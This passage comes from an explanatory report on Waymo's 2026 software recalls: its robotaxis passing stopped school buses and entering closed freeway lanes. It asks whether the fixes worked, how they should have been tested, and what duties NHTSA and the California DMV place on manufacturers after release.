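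Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October. Waymo validated a fix, then rolled it out in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars failed to detect the buses, so the faulty release would probably have passed a perception test on recordings. Finding the fault before release would have required a closed-loop test in which the bus stays stopped long enough for the car's software to re-evaluate its decision. The filing does not describe Waymo's pre-release tests, so it is unknown whether Waymo ran one like this.

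Waymo's fix may not have been sufficient. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but citations undercount failures, since even the first event in Waymo's own filing did not lead to one.

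The cause of the later incidents is still unknown. The August release may only have added to an older problem, which repairing the August fault would not remove. Waymo's engineers found that fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that cars had sometimes passed them before the release.

### Closed freeway lanes: did the remedy work?

Waymo's closed-lane recalls are an unusually well-documented test of a remedy. The dates below are all from 2026.

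| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
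| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
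| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

The account of events up to June comes from Waymo's report to NHTSA. The report describes the June software as better at recognising construction zones and more likely to prioritise them over other freeway hazards. The software also slows the car when it may be in such a zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

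Waymo's second filing describes the autumn events, according to Rivers and Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it was banning Waymo from the state's freeways, citing two incidents. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the first to 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. After the ban was announced, Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

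These records show that cars kept entering closed lanes after the whole fleet had the June software, and that the narrower operating scope did not prevent three more entries three days later. They do not show whether the June software helped, because the filings do not include the number of closures the cars encountered. The filings list 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars encountered three times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, the rate per closure fell by about 70%.

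The events also came in clusters, as 12 of the 13 spring events happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these events are not independent.

The published records do not describe Waymo's tests, so outsiders cannot tell why the remedy fell short. Waymo may have tested the June software on closures too similar to those that had caused trouble in the spring. A later release could also have undone the repair, or the autumn closures could have differed in some important way. Or the repair may have worked well but left a failure rate that was still too high for a fleet of this size.

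A stronger test would use closures from other cities and road contractors, including some with missing signs, displaced cones, or police vehicles instead of cones. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired cars entered fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. It resumed freeway driving 37 days after the May restriction, so much of that evidence would have had to come from recordings and simulation.

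Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Cars can have a good overall crash record and still have a serious weakness in construction zones, because they spend little time near them and a closed lane may be empty when a car enters it. The DMV based its decision on the repeated entries into closed lanes, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety".

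### Duties after release

NHTSA does not approve automated driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it under federal rules (Part 573). It can file the report before it has a remedy, as Waymo did with recall 26E086. A manufacturer that has already installed a fix still has to issue a recall. Waymo, for example, decided on the school-bus recall about two weeks after it had updated every affected car.

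NHTSA can also demand evidence. During the school-bus investigation, it asked Waymo to document similar incidents by 20 January 2026, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A company must therefore be able to search its logs for similar failures. Tesla told the agency it could not do this consistently for its crashes in reduced visibility.

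California has more direct control because driverless cars need a state permit. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, including by providing evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's public statement gives no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence on real roads.

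ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for developers to monitor AI components after release, assess the risks they find and recheck the safety argument after changes such as retraining. However, the specification is voluntary, and its 2024 edition is still current. It does not set how many unseen cases a repair must pass, so the manufacturer has to choose that number and justify it in its safety argument.
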